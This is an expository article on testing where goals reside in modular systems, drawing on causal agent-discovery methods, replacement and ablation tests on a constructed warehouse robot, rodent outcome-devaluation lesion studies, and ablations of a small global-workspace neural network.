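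The cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the policy still responds to q. But something other than the pursuit of cheese might be changing the policy, so the experimenter must also cut the effects of the choice itself, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chose. If the policy still changes whenever q changes, the change cannot be a way of getting cheese.

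Writing Ṽ for the mechanism of a variable V, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow W̃ → Ṽ *terminal* if

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut the effects of W on the variables it directly influences, and
- Ṽ does not respond to W̃ after the experimenter has cut the effects of V on the variables it directly influences.

| Arrow to the mouse's policy | Outcome's effects cut | Choice's effects cut | Result |
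|---|---|---|---|
| From the ice (X̃ → D̃) | response stops | response stops | not terminal: position is a means |
| From the cheese (Ũ → D̃) | response continues | response stops | terminal: cheese is an end |

The same method works for a robot that can reach the dock through either of two corridors. The engineer installs a conveyor that collects parcels at random times wherever the robot is, so that being at the dock no longer affects deliveries. The engineer then changes which corridor leads to the dock and gives the robot time to learn. If the robot switches corridors to reach the dock, it pursues being there for its own sake. If its choice of corridor no longer depends on where the dock is, the dock was only a means to deliveries.

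### From arrows to agents

A second algorithm uses the arrows to identify agents and what they pursue. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows link them, directly or through a chain. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm identifies no agents.

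The algorithm relies on changes in policy because changes in outcome are too common to be informative. Kenton and colleagues point out that intervening on almost any variable in a system changes the outcome. Ablation is a weak test for goals for the same reason.

### An actor and a critic

Actor–critic learning, a standard design in reinforcement learning, is the paper's closest example to a modular system. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic learns a list Q of predicted rewards, one for each action, and the actor learns to choose an action A that the critic rates highly. The action affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

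Suppose the experimenter changes how actions affect the state and holds every other mechanism fixed except the one under test. When the critic is under test, its rule changes because its old predictions are now wrong. When the actor is under test, its rule stays the same because the critic's ratings are held fixed. If both were free to learn, the change would reach the actor through the critic. The algorithm finds a terminal arrow from Y to the actor and another from W to the critic, with no link between the pairs. It therefore reports two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility.

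The system as a whole still learns to get reward. A model that includes only the action, the state and the reward has a single agent with reward as its utility, and Kenton and colleagues accept this as an accurate but less detailed description. A model that includes the critic but treats the actor as part of the environment is wrong, because the usual analysis of incentives then implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although it plainly is.

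Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that the earlier paper gave no argument for the single-agent description, and supply a proof. They require the simple model to predict the same results as the detailed one under corresponding interventions, and every intervention in the simple model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. The single-agent model of the actor and critic meets both conditions. A goal can therefore belong to a combination of parts even though no part has it as a utility.

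Merging parts doesn't always produce an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that merged parts do not form a "non-trivial" agent if all their rules are fixed and respond to nothing, and if the simple model still distinguishes every input that the detailed model does. They specify "non-trivial" because anything, even a rock, maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value.

How well a group can be modelled as a single agent also depends on how it combines its members' preferences. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared their total error with that of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels. Under median voting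 the error was 0.142, against 1.248 for the baseline, and under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism it was 0.062, against 1.254. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the single-agent model did worse than the baseline, at 5.077 against 4.645.

A voting rule plays much the same role as an arbiter, so competing specialists may be predictable as one agent under some arbiters but not others. The evidence is thin, since the researchers chose a convenient form for the countries' utility functions and present the simulation as a proof of concept. The poor result for the random dictator may also be due more to the difficulty of fitting a model to a random process than to a lack of agency.

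### The arbiter and the specialists as separate decisions

The tester applies the algorithm to a modular system by treating each specialist's offer and the arbiter's choice as separate possible decisions. A constructed example uses the warehouse robot with the bidding design, except that all its parts now keep learning. The model has six object-level variables: the two offers, the winning bid, the arbiter's choice, the parcels delivered and the final charge.

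The tester changes the mechanism of deliveries by moving the parcel hatch from the dock to the charger, and the mechanism of charging by moving the power supply to the dock. The tester leaves each change in place long enough for the part being tested to adapt, and freezes the rules of the other parts, as in the experiment with the actor and the critic. The tester also removes any further effects of deliveries, such as extra charging time earned for each parcel, because otherwise a part that pursued charge might seem to pursue deliveries.

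| Terminal arrows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| From parcels to the arbiter's rule only | The arbiter pursues deliveries |
| From parcels to the delivery specialist's rule only | The delivery specialist pursues deliveries |
| From parcels to both of those rules | The arbiter and the delivery specialist form one agent that pursues deliveries |
| From parcels to the delivery specialist's rule, from charge to the charging specialist's rule, and from the winning bid to the arbiter's rule | Three agents with different utilities |
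| None | No part of the finished robot is an agent |

In the three-agent case, the arbiter resembles the actor. It pursues high bids, whatever the specialists are bidding for. The question of which specialist holds the robot's goal then has no fixed answer, because the robot works toward deliveries when the delivery specialist wins and toward charging when the charging specialist wins.

In the valuation design, suppose training rewards the specialists for accurate forecasts and the arbiter for choosing the plan with the highest parcel forecast. When the hatch moves, the specialists' forecasts change. If the tester freezes the specialists, the arbiter keeps choosing the dock, because that plan still has the highest forecast. The algorithm would therefore find that the specialists pursue accuracy and the arbiter pursues a high forecast. The robot as a whole would have actual deliveries as its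 utility, but no single part would.

A replacement test could still show that the arbiter holds the goal. Changing the arbiter's rule from "most parcels" to "most charge" changes the robot's goal, while replacing the specialists with other accurate forecasters does not. This is compatible with the causal result, because the causal algorithm shows which variable each part adapts to, while the replacement test shows which part determines the goal of the whole robot. A tester who wants to know where to intervene in the finished robot needs the replacement test. The causal result is still useful because it shows that the arbiter follows the forecasts even when they are wrong.

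The number of experiments grows quickly. With six object-level variables and six mechanisms, there are 132 ordered pairs to test. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be up to 1,024 settings of the other ten variables for every pair. In the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post summarising the paper, Kenton, its first author, estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the number of settings grows exponentially. He suggests merging variables when the test would take too long. He expects this to preserve whether there is any agency in the system, but not the number of agents, which is needed to separate an arbiter from its specialists.

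### What the correctness theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in *Discovering Agents* guarantees the right answer under five assumptions. Each of them can fail in a modular system.

**Separate agents have separate utilities.** Any group of decisions and utilities linked by causal paths must belong to one agent and include at least one decision and one utility. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. The algorithm wrongly merges them into one agent. It would probably also merge specialists that had trained together on a single reward, even if an engineer could easily separate them. In another counterexample, agent A's choice affects only agent B's utility, while B's choice affects the utilities of both. A can therefore influence its own utility only by adopting a policy that B responds to. The algorithm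 classifies A's decision and utility as chance variables, so it doesn't detect A as an agent. It might also miss a specialist that benefits only from how other specialists react to its broadcasts.

The test requires every agent to choose optimally in every situation and after every mechanism intervention. If a specialist pursues deliveries but is too clumsy to adapt when the hatch moves, the experimenter finds no arrow and may conclude that the specialist lacks that goal. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a missing goal from a lack of ability.

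**The algorithm assumes that every agent breaks ties in a fixed order.** If an arbiter switched at random between equally good options, its rule might appear to respond to the hatch even after the tester had cut the effects of the arbiter's choice. The algorithm would then discard a genuine terminal arrow.

The algorithm assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Without this assumption, it could misclassify a chance variable as a decision because the variable's mechanism happened to respond in the pattern used to identify decisions.

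The test assumes that the experimenter can set every mechanism to any deterministic function of its causes. This is easy in a simulation but not always possible in a real warehouse, where, for example, nobody can make driving charge the battery.

Kenton and colleagues call their assumptions more benign, apart from the one about separate agents. That seems optimistic for the assumption that agents choose optimally, since few trained systems would satisfy it. The algorithm will still find a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility or a variable on the way to it, that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, however, the algorithm may also report decisions that aren't there.

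### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring.

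The same applies to most policies learned by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training, so it won't change when its actions start to have different effects, although retraining would produce a different policy. The agent is therefore the training process together with the policy. Kenton and colleagues accept that this is inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

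For a modular system with fixed rules, the test will find no agent in any of the parts, even if the system looks purposeful. The tester can include the training process and rerun it for each experiment, but then the result describes training as well as the finished system. Systems made of language models may be easier to test, because they can sometimes adapt to a change that the tester describes in words. Kenton and colleagues say the same of people, because a tester can tell them that their actions now have different consequences.

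### Exchanging a part before or after training

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes interventions made before agents select their policies from interventions made afterwards. A pre-policy intervention acts on mechanism variables, so the agents can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention acts on object-level variables, and the agents keep their existing policies. Swapping a module before training corresponds to a pre-policy intervention, and swapping it in a finished system to a post-policy one.

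Replacing a specialist before training can give the opposite result from replacing it afterwards. At a charge of 50, the delivery specialist in the constructed bidding robot outbids the charging specialist by 0.6 to 0.5. Suppose an engineer replaces the delivery specialist with one that bids half as much. In a finished robot with both weights fixed at 1, the delivery bid falls to 0.3, so the robot goes to the charger. If the engineer instead makes the replacement before training, and training adjusts the arbiter's weights to maximise deliveries, the weight for delivery bids could rise to 2. The weighted bid would then be 0.6 again, and the robot would go to the dock.

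The late exchange shows that the finished robot's choice depends on the size of the delivery bids. The early exchange shows that training for deliveries can make up for a weak bidder, which suggests that the goal comes from the training objective. An engineer needs the late exchange to plan a module swap in a working robot and the early exchange to choose modules for a new one.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to intermediate cases, where each agent can see only some of the interventions. For example, a tester could retrain the arbiter around a new delivery specialist while keeping the charging specialist frozen. Any report of a replacement test should therefore state which parts had a chance to adapt, since those parts may have compensated for the change.

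How engineers made a part can matter as much as when they installed it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier work proposed this design to remove the incentive to change users' opinions, since the system's utility depends on predicted clicks rather than real ones. But if engineers fit the user model to past data, it will reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions and clicks. If people had reacted differently, the model would have been different, and so would the policy trained on it. By the causal test, the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. This link may be absent if engineers build the user model by another method, so two user models with the same role in a diagram of the finished system could lead to different verdicts.

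### What counts as a mechanism?

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse whose choices have essentially the same causal structure as in the earlier example, but they don't label any variables as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent in the labelled version but not in the unlabelled one. They also criticise it for giving only a yes-or-no verdict and for being theoretical rather than usable in practice. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers.

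MEG does not require such labels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing it under interventions might help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the usual situations, but they leave that for future work.

The researcher Ryan Carey raised a similar problem in a comment on Kenton's forum post. To apply the definition to a physical system, one has to know what counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that there is an objective answer for a spinal reflex or an ant's decision to fight. In reply, Everitt pointed to an appendix of *Discovering Agents* that derives the mechanisms from repeated play. In its example, a program repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward, and its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. Leaving the first round's choice and reward out of the model gives a direct arrow from the way rewards work to the later policy.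 Merging each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round then gives the usual diagram. Everitt said that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects the agency of evolution, as a thermostat reflects the agency of its designers. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt without evolving again.

Everitt's answer works fairly well for software that runs in clearly separate episodes, because its code and weights persist between episodes while its messages and positions don't. Workspace systems are harder to divide this way, because what they broadcast in one cycle can affect which offers win in the next. For example, if an episode is the whole task, the instruction to count one team's passes is an object-level event within it. If an episode is a single cycle, the instruction persists across episodes and looks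 like part of the arbiter's rule. A tester should choose the episode length before starting and check whether another reasonable choice changes the verdict.

The result also depends on which object-level variables the model includes. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a blueprint that determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes it the utility. The abstract of the journal version, which Kenton and colleagues reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly limits the claim to discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

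The result for the robot that heads for the dock also depends on which variables the tester includes in the model. If the model includes the robot's location but not the parcels, the algorithm will label being at the dock as the robot's utility, even if the robot goes there only to deliver parcels.

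## Removing and replacing specialists

The tester can remove or replace a part even in a robot whose parts can't adapt to a moved parcel hatch. Specialists are a natural place to start because they usually have labels, such as "delivery", that suggest a goal.

### Swapping specialists in the warehouse robot

At a charge of 50, the constructed robot goes to the dock in both the bidding design and the valuation design. If the tester unplugs the delivery specialist, the charger plan is the only offer left, so the robot goes to the charger. Deliveries stop in both designs, so the tester can't tell them apart. The arbiter in the valuation design would still pick the plan with the most parcels, but no specialist offers it a plan with any parcels.

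Unplugging the charging specialist is a little more informative. Over the seven trials with charges from 25 to 85, the bidding robot's delivery score rises from 0.71 to 1, because the charging specialist had been winning the bidding at charges of 25 and 35. The valuation robot scores 1 before and after. The tester learns that the charging specialist could draw the bidding robot away from the dock. But a robot with only one offer has no choice, so its perfect score is poor evidence of where a preference for deliveries is located.

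The tester then replaces the charging specialist with a tidying specialist, which offers a plan to clear packaging from the aisles and always bids 0.8. In the bidding design, this bid beats the delivery specialist's 0.6, so the robot tidies in all seven trials and its delivery score falls from 0.71 to 0. In the valuation design, the tidying plan is forecast to deliver 0 parcels, against 3 for the dock plan, and the robot delivers every time.

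The valuation robot might have ignored the new specialist for a purely technical reason, such as an arbiter that can't read the specialist's messages. To rule this out, the tester can unplug the delivery specialist for one run. If the robot then tidies, the new specialist works.

The test result also depends on the size of the bid. A tidying specialist that bid 0.4 would have lost to the delivery specialist, and the bidding robot would have looked as committed to deliveries as the valuation robot. The tester can avoid this mistake by raising the bid in steps. The bidding robot switches to tidying once the bid passes 0.6, whereas the valuation robot never switches, however much packaging the new specialist forecasts it will clear.

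Neither the charging specialist nor the delivery specialist in the bidding robot meets both conditions for a goal-bearing component. Replacing the charging specialist ended the deliveries, so it meets the change condition for delivery, a goal it never had. It fails the persistence condition because the deliveries also end if the tester keeps it and replaces the delivery specialist with the tidying specialist. The delivery specialist fails the persistence condition too, because it was still in place when the robot took up tidying.

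Replacing the delivery specialist with the tidying specialist also removes the dock plan. The arbiter in the valuation design must then choose between two plans with 0 parcels each, so deliveries stop for the same reason as after the ablation. A better substitute would offer both plans but favour tidying, for example by bidding 0.8 for tidying and 0.2 for the dock. The bidding robot would then tidy, while the valuation robot would still deliver.

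| Change at a charge of 50 | Bidding design | Valuation design |
|---|---|---|
| None | dock (0.6 against 0.5) | dock (3 parcels against 0) |
| Delivery specialist removed | charger (only offer) | charger (only offer) |
| Charging specialist replaced by a tidying one | tidies (0.8 against 0.6) | dock (3 against 0) |
| Delivery specialist replaced by a tidying one | tidies (0.8 against 0.5) | no deliveries (0 against 0) |
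| Delivery specialist replaced by one that offers both plans and favours tidying | tidies (0.8 against 0.5 and 0.2) | dock (3 against 0 and 0) |

A tester who replaces a specialist should therefore change its aim but leave the system an option that serves the old goal. If the specialist withholds that option, the tester can't find out whether the system would have chosen it. Withholding an option does give the specialist power over the system, much as setting the agenda gives someone power over a meeting.

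### Devaluing an outcome

Psychologists can't add a tidying specialist to a rat, so they change how much the animal values an outcome and leave its possible actions alone. Bradfield, Hart and Balleine (2013) describe the standard procedure, outcome devaluation, in *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*.

A hungry rat first learns to press two levers, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenter then lowers the value of one food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by repeatedly pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets access to the levers again, but neither produces food. If the rat now presses less on the lever for the devalued food, its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, psychologists classify the pressing as a habit, which the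 lever and its surroundings trigger regardless of what the pressing produces.

The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat that no longer wanted them could learn then that the lever wasn't worth pressing. Without food, the rat has to rely on what it learned earlier about which lever gives which food, and on how much it wants that food now. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, use these as two criteria for goal-directed behaviour: it must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the time.

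The second lever leaves the rat something worth doing, as the spare dock plan did for the robot. A rat that is merely tired or full should slow down on both levers.

A related test, contingency degradation, focuses on the first criterion. The experimenter starts delivering one of the foods whether or not the rat presses the lever that earns it. Pressing no longer changes how much of that food the rat gets, so a goal-directed rat presses that lever less.

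### Damage to one brain region

Researchers test whether this sensitivity to value depends on a brain region by destroying it in some animals, often with a toxin that kills neurons. They compare these animals with controls that had sham surgery, the same operation without the toxin.

A 2003 experiment that Dolan and Dayan summarise compared two neighbouring regions at the front of the rat brain, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex. Researchers damaged the prelimbic cortex in 11 rats and the infralimbic cortex in 11 others, and performed sham surgery on 10 more. After checking the damage under a microscope, they kept 10 rats in the prelimbic group and 7 in the infralimbic group.

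After surgery, each rat learned to press a lever for one food in one box and for a different food in another. It earned about 500 rewards in one box over 20 sessions and 50 in the other over five sessions. The rat then ate one of the foods freely for an hour, and the researchers measured its pressing for 15 minutes in each box, without rewards. Two days later they repeated the test with the other food. Because the rat had just eaten before both tests, the comparison depended on which food it had eaten rather than on whether it was full.

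| Group | Rats analysed | Lever with limited training | Lever with extended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | 10 | pressed less for devalued food | no reliable difference |
| Prelimbic damage | 10 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Infralimbic damage | 7 | pressed less for devalued food | pressed less for devalued food |

The control rats were goal-directed after a little training and habitual after a lot. Rats with prelimbic damage behaved habitually from the start, and rats with infralimbic damage never formed the habit. By the end of training all three groups were pressing at similar rates, so the damage hadn't affected their ability to press a lever. The evidence is less decisive than the table suggests, because the interaction between lesion, training and devaluation only just reached significance (F(2,24) = 3.5, p < 0.05).

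The pattern is more convincing because the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives input from the cortex, has a similar division. *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* reports that damage to the rear of the upper inner striatum, before training, made rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the upper outer striatum. They trained rats to press for sugar solution on a schedule known to produce habits, and the rats with this damage remained goal-directed.

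The result depends on how the researcher divides the brain into parts, as it does with a robot. Khamassi and Humphries (2012) point out in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* that only the rear of the dorsomedial striatum (the upper inner part of the striatum) clearly supports goal-directed behaviour. Damage to the front leaves goal-directed learning intact and may make rats more sensitive to contingency degradation. A lesion that covered the whole dorsomedial striatum would mix these effects.

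The effect of removing a part can also depend on when it is removed. Dolan and Dayan report that prelimbic damage disrupts goal-directed behaviour if it occurs before training but not after. Rats seem to need the region to learn what their actions lead to, but not to use that knowledge later. A researcher who operated only on trained rats could easily have concluded that the prelimbic cortex has nothing to do with goals. The same distinction applies to replacing a robot's specialist before or after training.

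The choice of task can also produce a false positive. Bradfield and colleagues discuss rabbits that had to turn a wheel at the sound of a tone to avoid a shock. Rabbits with damage to the anterior and mediodorsal nuclei of the thalamus never mastered this. But the tone itself predicted the shock, so the rabbits may have been reacting to it without knowing what turning the wheel achieved. Their failure therefore doesn't establish that both nuclei are necessary for acting towards a goal. When other researchers tested rats with damage only to the anterior nuclei on levers with no such signal, the rats passed both the devaluation and the contingency test. The mediodorsal nucleus does seem to matter for learning goal-directed actions, and Bradfield and colleagues present evidence that it works together with the prelimbic cortex. If so, the ability depends on a circuit that includes both regions.

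Even devaluation tests can give conflicting results about whether a brain region tracks value. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, damaged another frontal region in rats and devalued a food in two settings. The damage disrupted the rats' response to devaluation when a cue had signalled the food, but not when the rats had earned the food by their own actions.

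### What an animal values and whether it acts on it

In the devaluation studies, the experimenter decides which food loses its value, by feeding it to the rat or making the rat ill. The lesion affects whether the rat's pressing follows that change. These studies therefore show whether behaviour tracks the value of an outcome, but not which outcome the animal values or where in the brain it holds a preference for pellets over sugar.

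*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* illustrates the difference in mice. The mice learned to press levers on two schedules. Rewards depended on the number of presses in the first, which tends to keep behaviour goal-directed, and on elapsed time in the second, which encourages habits. After devaluation, control mice pressed less only on the first schedule, while mice with premotor damage didn't press less on either. The damaged mice still ate similar amounts when food was freely available (0.60 g of pellets against 0.52 g for the controls, and 0.95 g of sugar solution against 0.82 g). Their appetite for the foods seemed intact, but it no longer guided their pressing.

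Lesions can also leave competence intact. According to *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats with prelimbic or infralimbic lesions learned a sequence of actions as well as controls did. A rat can therefore perform a task well even when its reason for doing so has changed from wanting the result to habit.

People can have a similar deficit. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses a study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients had more trouble adjusting their behaviour when a goal changed than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere. With only six patients, the study is more useful for checking whether the animal results extend to humans than for showing precisely which area is responsible.

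A warehouse equivalent would be a customer cancelling all the day's parcels. One robot stops going to the dock, while another keeps driving there out of habit. If damage makes the first robot behave like the second, the damaged part was needed to connect the value of deliveries to the robot's route. The tester still doesn't know what made deliveries valuable to the robot. Finding out would require a replacement part that made the robot value something else, which none of these lesion studies had.

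The infralimbic result is ambiguous in another way. The region might store habits, like a specialist with its own plan, or it might act as an arbitrator that favors habits over goal-directed actions. Removing it would prevent habits from taking over in either case. Experiments that stimulate the brain's proposed arbitrator address the second possibility more directly.

### Damage that strengthens a function

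Lesion studies rest on the assumption that damage removes the region's function. That is reasonable if a toxin has killed the neurons, but milder damage can have the opposite effect. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (2025) injected a bacterial toxin into the rear of rats' dorsomedial striatum to inflame it. The rats became more goal-directed than normal, whereas destroying this region makes rats act out of habit.

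The first experiment compared 16 inflamed rats with 14 controls. The researchers kept the rats only mildly hungry, which weakens the effect of devaluation in healthy animals. Both groups pressed less for the devalued food, but the difference was larger in the inflamed group (p = 0.035 for the interaction). When the same rats were hungrier, the groups no longer differed.

In the second experiment, 23 inflamed rats and 18 controls pressed a single lever for sugar solution on a schedule that encourages habits. The researchers then made the solution unpleasant for some rats in each group by pairing it with illness. These rats pressed less than the others in the inflamed group, but about as much as the others in the control group (p = 0.043 for the interaction). The inflamed rats had therefore stayed goal-directed, while the controls had formed a habit.

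Inflamed rats were also more motivated. When each reward required five more presses than the last, they kept pressing longer before giving up. Abiero and colleagues concede that this may have contributed to the first result, but argue that it can't explain the second, because stronger motivation usually speeds up habit formation. This is a fair reply, although it relies on earlier research. Comparing inflamed and control rats with equal motivation would have been a more direct check.

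The likely mechanism makes it even harder to treat damage as a simple loss of function. Inflammation didn't significantly change the number of neurons, but it increased the number of astrocytes, cells that support neurons and influence their activity. In slices of brain tissue, neurons from the inflamed region seemed to fire less readily. The researchers then used a drug to activate a signalling pathway in the astrocytes of otherwise healthy rats. This made nearby neurons fire more readily, at least in the seven cells they recorded, and it abolished sensitivity to devaluation in 12 rats. So rats became more goal-directed when the neurons were less excitable, but lost goal-directed control when the neurons were either more excitable or dead. Abiero and colleagues suspect that goal-directed behaviour needs precise coordination among groups of neurons, which would explain why the overall level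 of activity doesn't predict the effect.

Faults in a robot can be just as misleading. Suppose the battery sensor in the bidding design breaks and always reads 0. The charging specialist then bids 1 in every trial and beats the delivery specialist's 0.6, so the delivery score falls to 0. Unplugging the charging specialist would have raised the score to 1. A tester who treated this fault as equivalent to removing the charging specialist would expect the wrong behaviour, and might conclude that the charging specialist had been responsible for the deliveries.

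### How a network came to see deer everywhere

Removing a part can also make the remaining parts seem to have acquired a preference. Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, found a clear case in a network that sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as deer, cat and airplane, after receiving them one pixel at a time. The network was very small even for its time, with 24 subnetworks of 32 units each. One subnetwork acted as the workspace, and the others could exchange signals only through it. The complete network classified 62.59% of the test images correctly.

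After training, Ennis and colleagues removed one subnetwork at a time by setting all its connections to zero. Without subnetwork 9, the network mostly lost its ability to recognise deer. Without subnetwork 18, it labelled most pictures of animals "deer" and never answered "cat" or "dog". The two subnetworks seemed to have opposite roles, perhaps with subnetwork 9 signalling "deer" and subnetwork 18 signalling "not deer", which would normally counteract the first signal.

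Removing both at once tested whether they had been pushing in opposite directions. If so, the network might have returned to roughly normal behaviour. The number of "deer" answers did return to normal, but that count alone would have been misleading. Only 254 of the 1,000 deer pictures got the right label, the network still never answered "cat" or "dog", and it now overused "airplane".

Ennis and colleagues found a better explanation by removing only the connections from each subnetwork to the final answer. The answers "cat" and "dog" depended on the final state of subnetwork 18, and "deer" depended on that of subnetwork 9. Without subnetwork 18, the network could no longer answer "cat" or "dog", so it answered "deer" by default. They found no sign of a separate "not deer" signal.

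This result is about classification, but the same error is easy to make about goals. After the tester unplugs the delivery specialist, the warehouse robot charges its battery constantly because charging is the only bid left. A tester could wrongly conclude that the delivery specialist had been suppressing an urge to charge. Installing another specialist with a strong bid would show which explanation is right, because the robot would then stop charging even though the delivery specialist was still missing.

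Other ablations in the same paper show that a part can be necessary for a task without being specialised for it. Removing the workspace subnetwork ruined the network's performance, as expected, since all the others communicate through it. In a different version, where a random half of all pairs of subnetworks were connected, removing almost any subnetwork destroyed the ability to recognise frogs. A tester who had removed only one might have reported finding the "frog" module. The complete network recognised horses about as accurately as frogs, but horse recognition survived most of the removals, perhaps because subnetworks can stand in for one another. Single ablations can miss a goal for the same reason if redundant specialists hold it.

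Subnetwork 9 was important for deer because of how the rest of the network had learned to use it, and other subnetworks with distinct roles also depended on the rest of the network for them. Training adjusted only the links between subnetworks and the connections to the input and the output, so each subnetwork's internal connections kept their random starting values. Ennis and colleagues didn't test whether the same subnetwork would take on the same role if they trained the network again.

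### A specialist's subgoal and the system's goal

Before replacing a specialist, the tester should also work out the specialist's purpose, which may differ from the system's. Suppose a door usually blocks the constructed robot's way to the dock. The delivery specialist calls a door routine, which tries various ways of opening the door until a sensor indicates that it is open. The routine's subgoal is to have the door open, but the robot as a whole needs it open only to reach the dock.

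The way the rest of the program uses the routine is good evidence of this subgoal, and better than the routine's name. The attempts stop as soon as the door is open, and the robot then drives through. An engineer could infer the subgoal from this behavior even if every label were meaningless.

It can be harder to tell whether the routine does its job well. Suppose it always switches on the aisle lights before opening the door. This step is wasted if the routine's only job is to open the door, and it also counts against the routine if another part of the robot is meant to save electricity. But if the robot is supposed to keep the aisles lit for human workers, switching on the lights is part of the job, even though the routine's code could be identical and nothing in it refers to workers.

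Replacing the routine with one that leaves the lights off would help distinguish these cases. If the robot then finds another way to switch them on, lighting the aisles is probably one of its goals. If the aisles stay dark, the tester has learned less, because the robot may never have had this goal or may have relied on the old routine to achieve it.

The tester can separate the subgoal from the goal of delivering by installing a routine that keeps the door shut and leaving a longer route to the dock open. If the robot takes the longer route, it has lost the subgoal but kept the goal. Without that route, the robot would be stuck at the door, and the tester couldn't tell whether it had lost the goal or the ability to achieve it.

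A replacement can also pass every test inside the routine and still be a bad substitute. For example, a new routine might open the door by ramming it. The sensor would report an open door and deliveries would continue, so the tester might consider the two routines equivalent until someone noticed the damage. The robot would not have acquired a goal of damaging doors. The old routine opened them gently, but nobody had recorded that as a requirement for its replacement.

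## Changing the arbiter and the salience criteria

The constructed robot with the valuation design keeps making deliveries no matter which specialists the tester installs, as long as they forecast accurately and one of them offers a trip to the dock. This suggests that the arbiter holds the goal, but only by elimination. A direct test is to change the arbiter and keep the specialists the same. In a team of language models, testers can do this by replacing the orchestrator that assigns the work.

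An arbiter gives each offer a score and then applies a selection rule, such as "pick the highest score". A new scoring formula can give the robot a new goal, while a new selection rule can reverse its old goal or stop it from acting. The tester should change only one of these at a time, because after replacing the whole arbiter they couldn't tell which change had produced the result.

### New scores under the same rule

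In the bidding design, the delivery specialist wins by 0.6 to 0.5 at a charge of 50. If the tester raises the weight w on charging bids and keeps the other weight at 1, the robot goes to the charger when

0.5w > 0.6, or w > 1.2.

At a weight of w = 1.5, for example, the charging specialist wins 0.75 to 0.6. The robot chooses the charger whenever its charge is below 100 − 60/w, so raising w from 1 to 1.5 moves that limit from 40 to 60. The delivery score over the seven trials with charges from 25 to 85 then falls from 0.71 to 0.43.

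In the valuation design, suppose the tester makes the arbiter score each plan by its final charge instead of its parcels. The charger plan now scores 90 and the dock plan 30. A trip to the charger always leaves the battery fuller than a trip to the dock, so the robot charges in all seven trials and its delivery score falls from 1 to 0.

Changing the weights in the bidding design can do much less than the other change, though the two look alike, because the weights affect only the size of each bid. The tester can make a specialist win more or less often, but every trip is still one that a specialist proposed by its own criteria. If neither specialist takes tyre wear into account, no setting of the weights will make the robot save its tyres.

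An arbiter that receives forecasts can favour any outcome they include, even one that no specialist pursues. Suppose each forecast also gives the driving distance, which is 40 metres for the dock and 15 for the charger. If the arbiter picks the shortest trip, the robot reduces wear on its tyres. At first it would look like a robot that wants a full battery, because both would go to the charger every time. If the tester moves the charger to 60 metres away, the robot that saves its tyres goes to the dock instead.

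Even this arbiter can't favour an outcome that the forecasts leave out or choose a plan that no specialist proposes. For example, it can't choose to stay parked, which is the best way to save tyres, because neither specialist proposes that.

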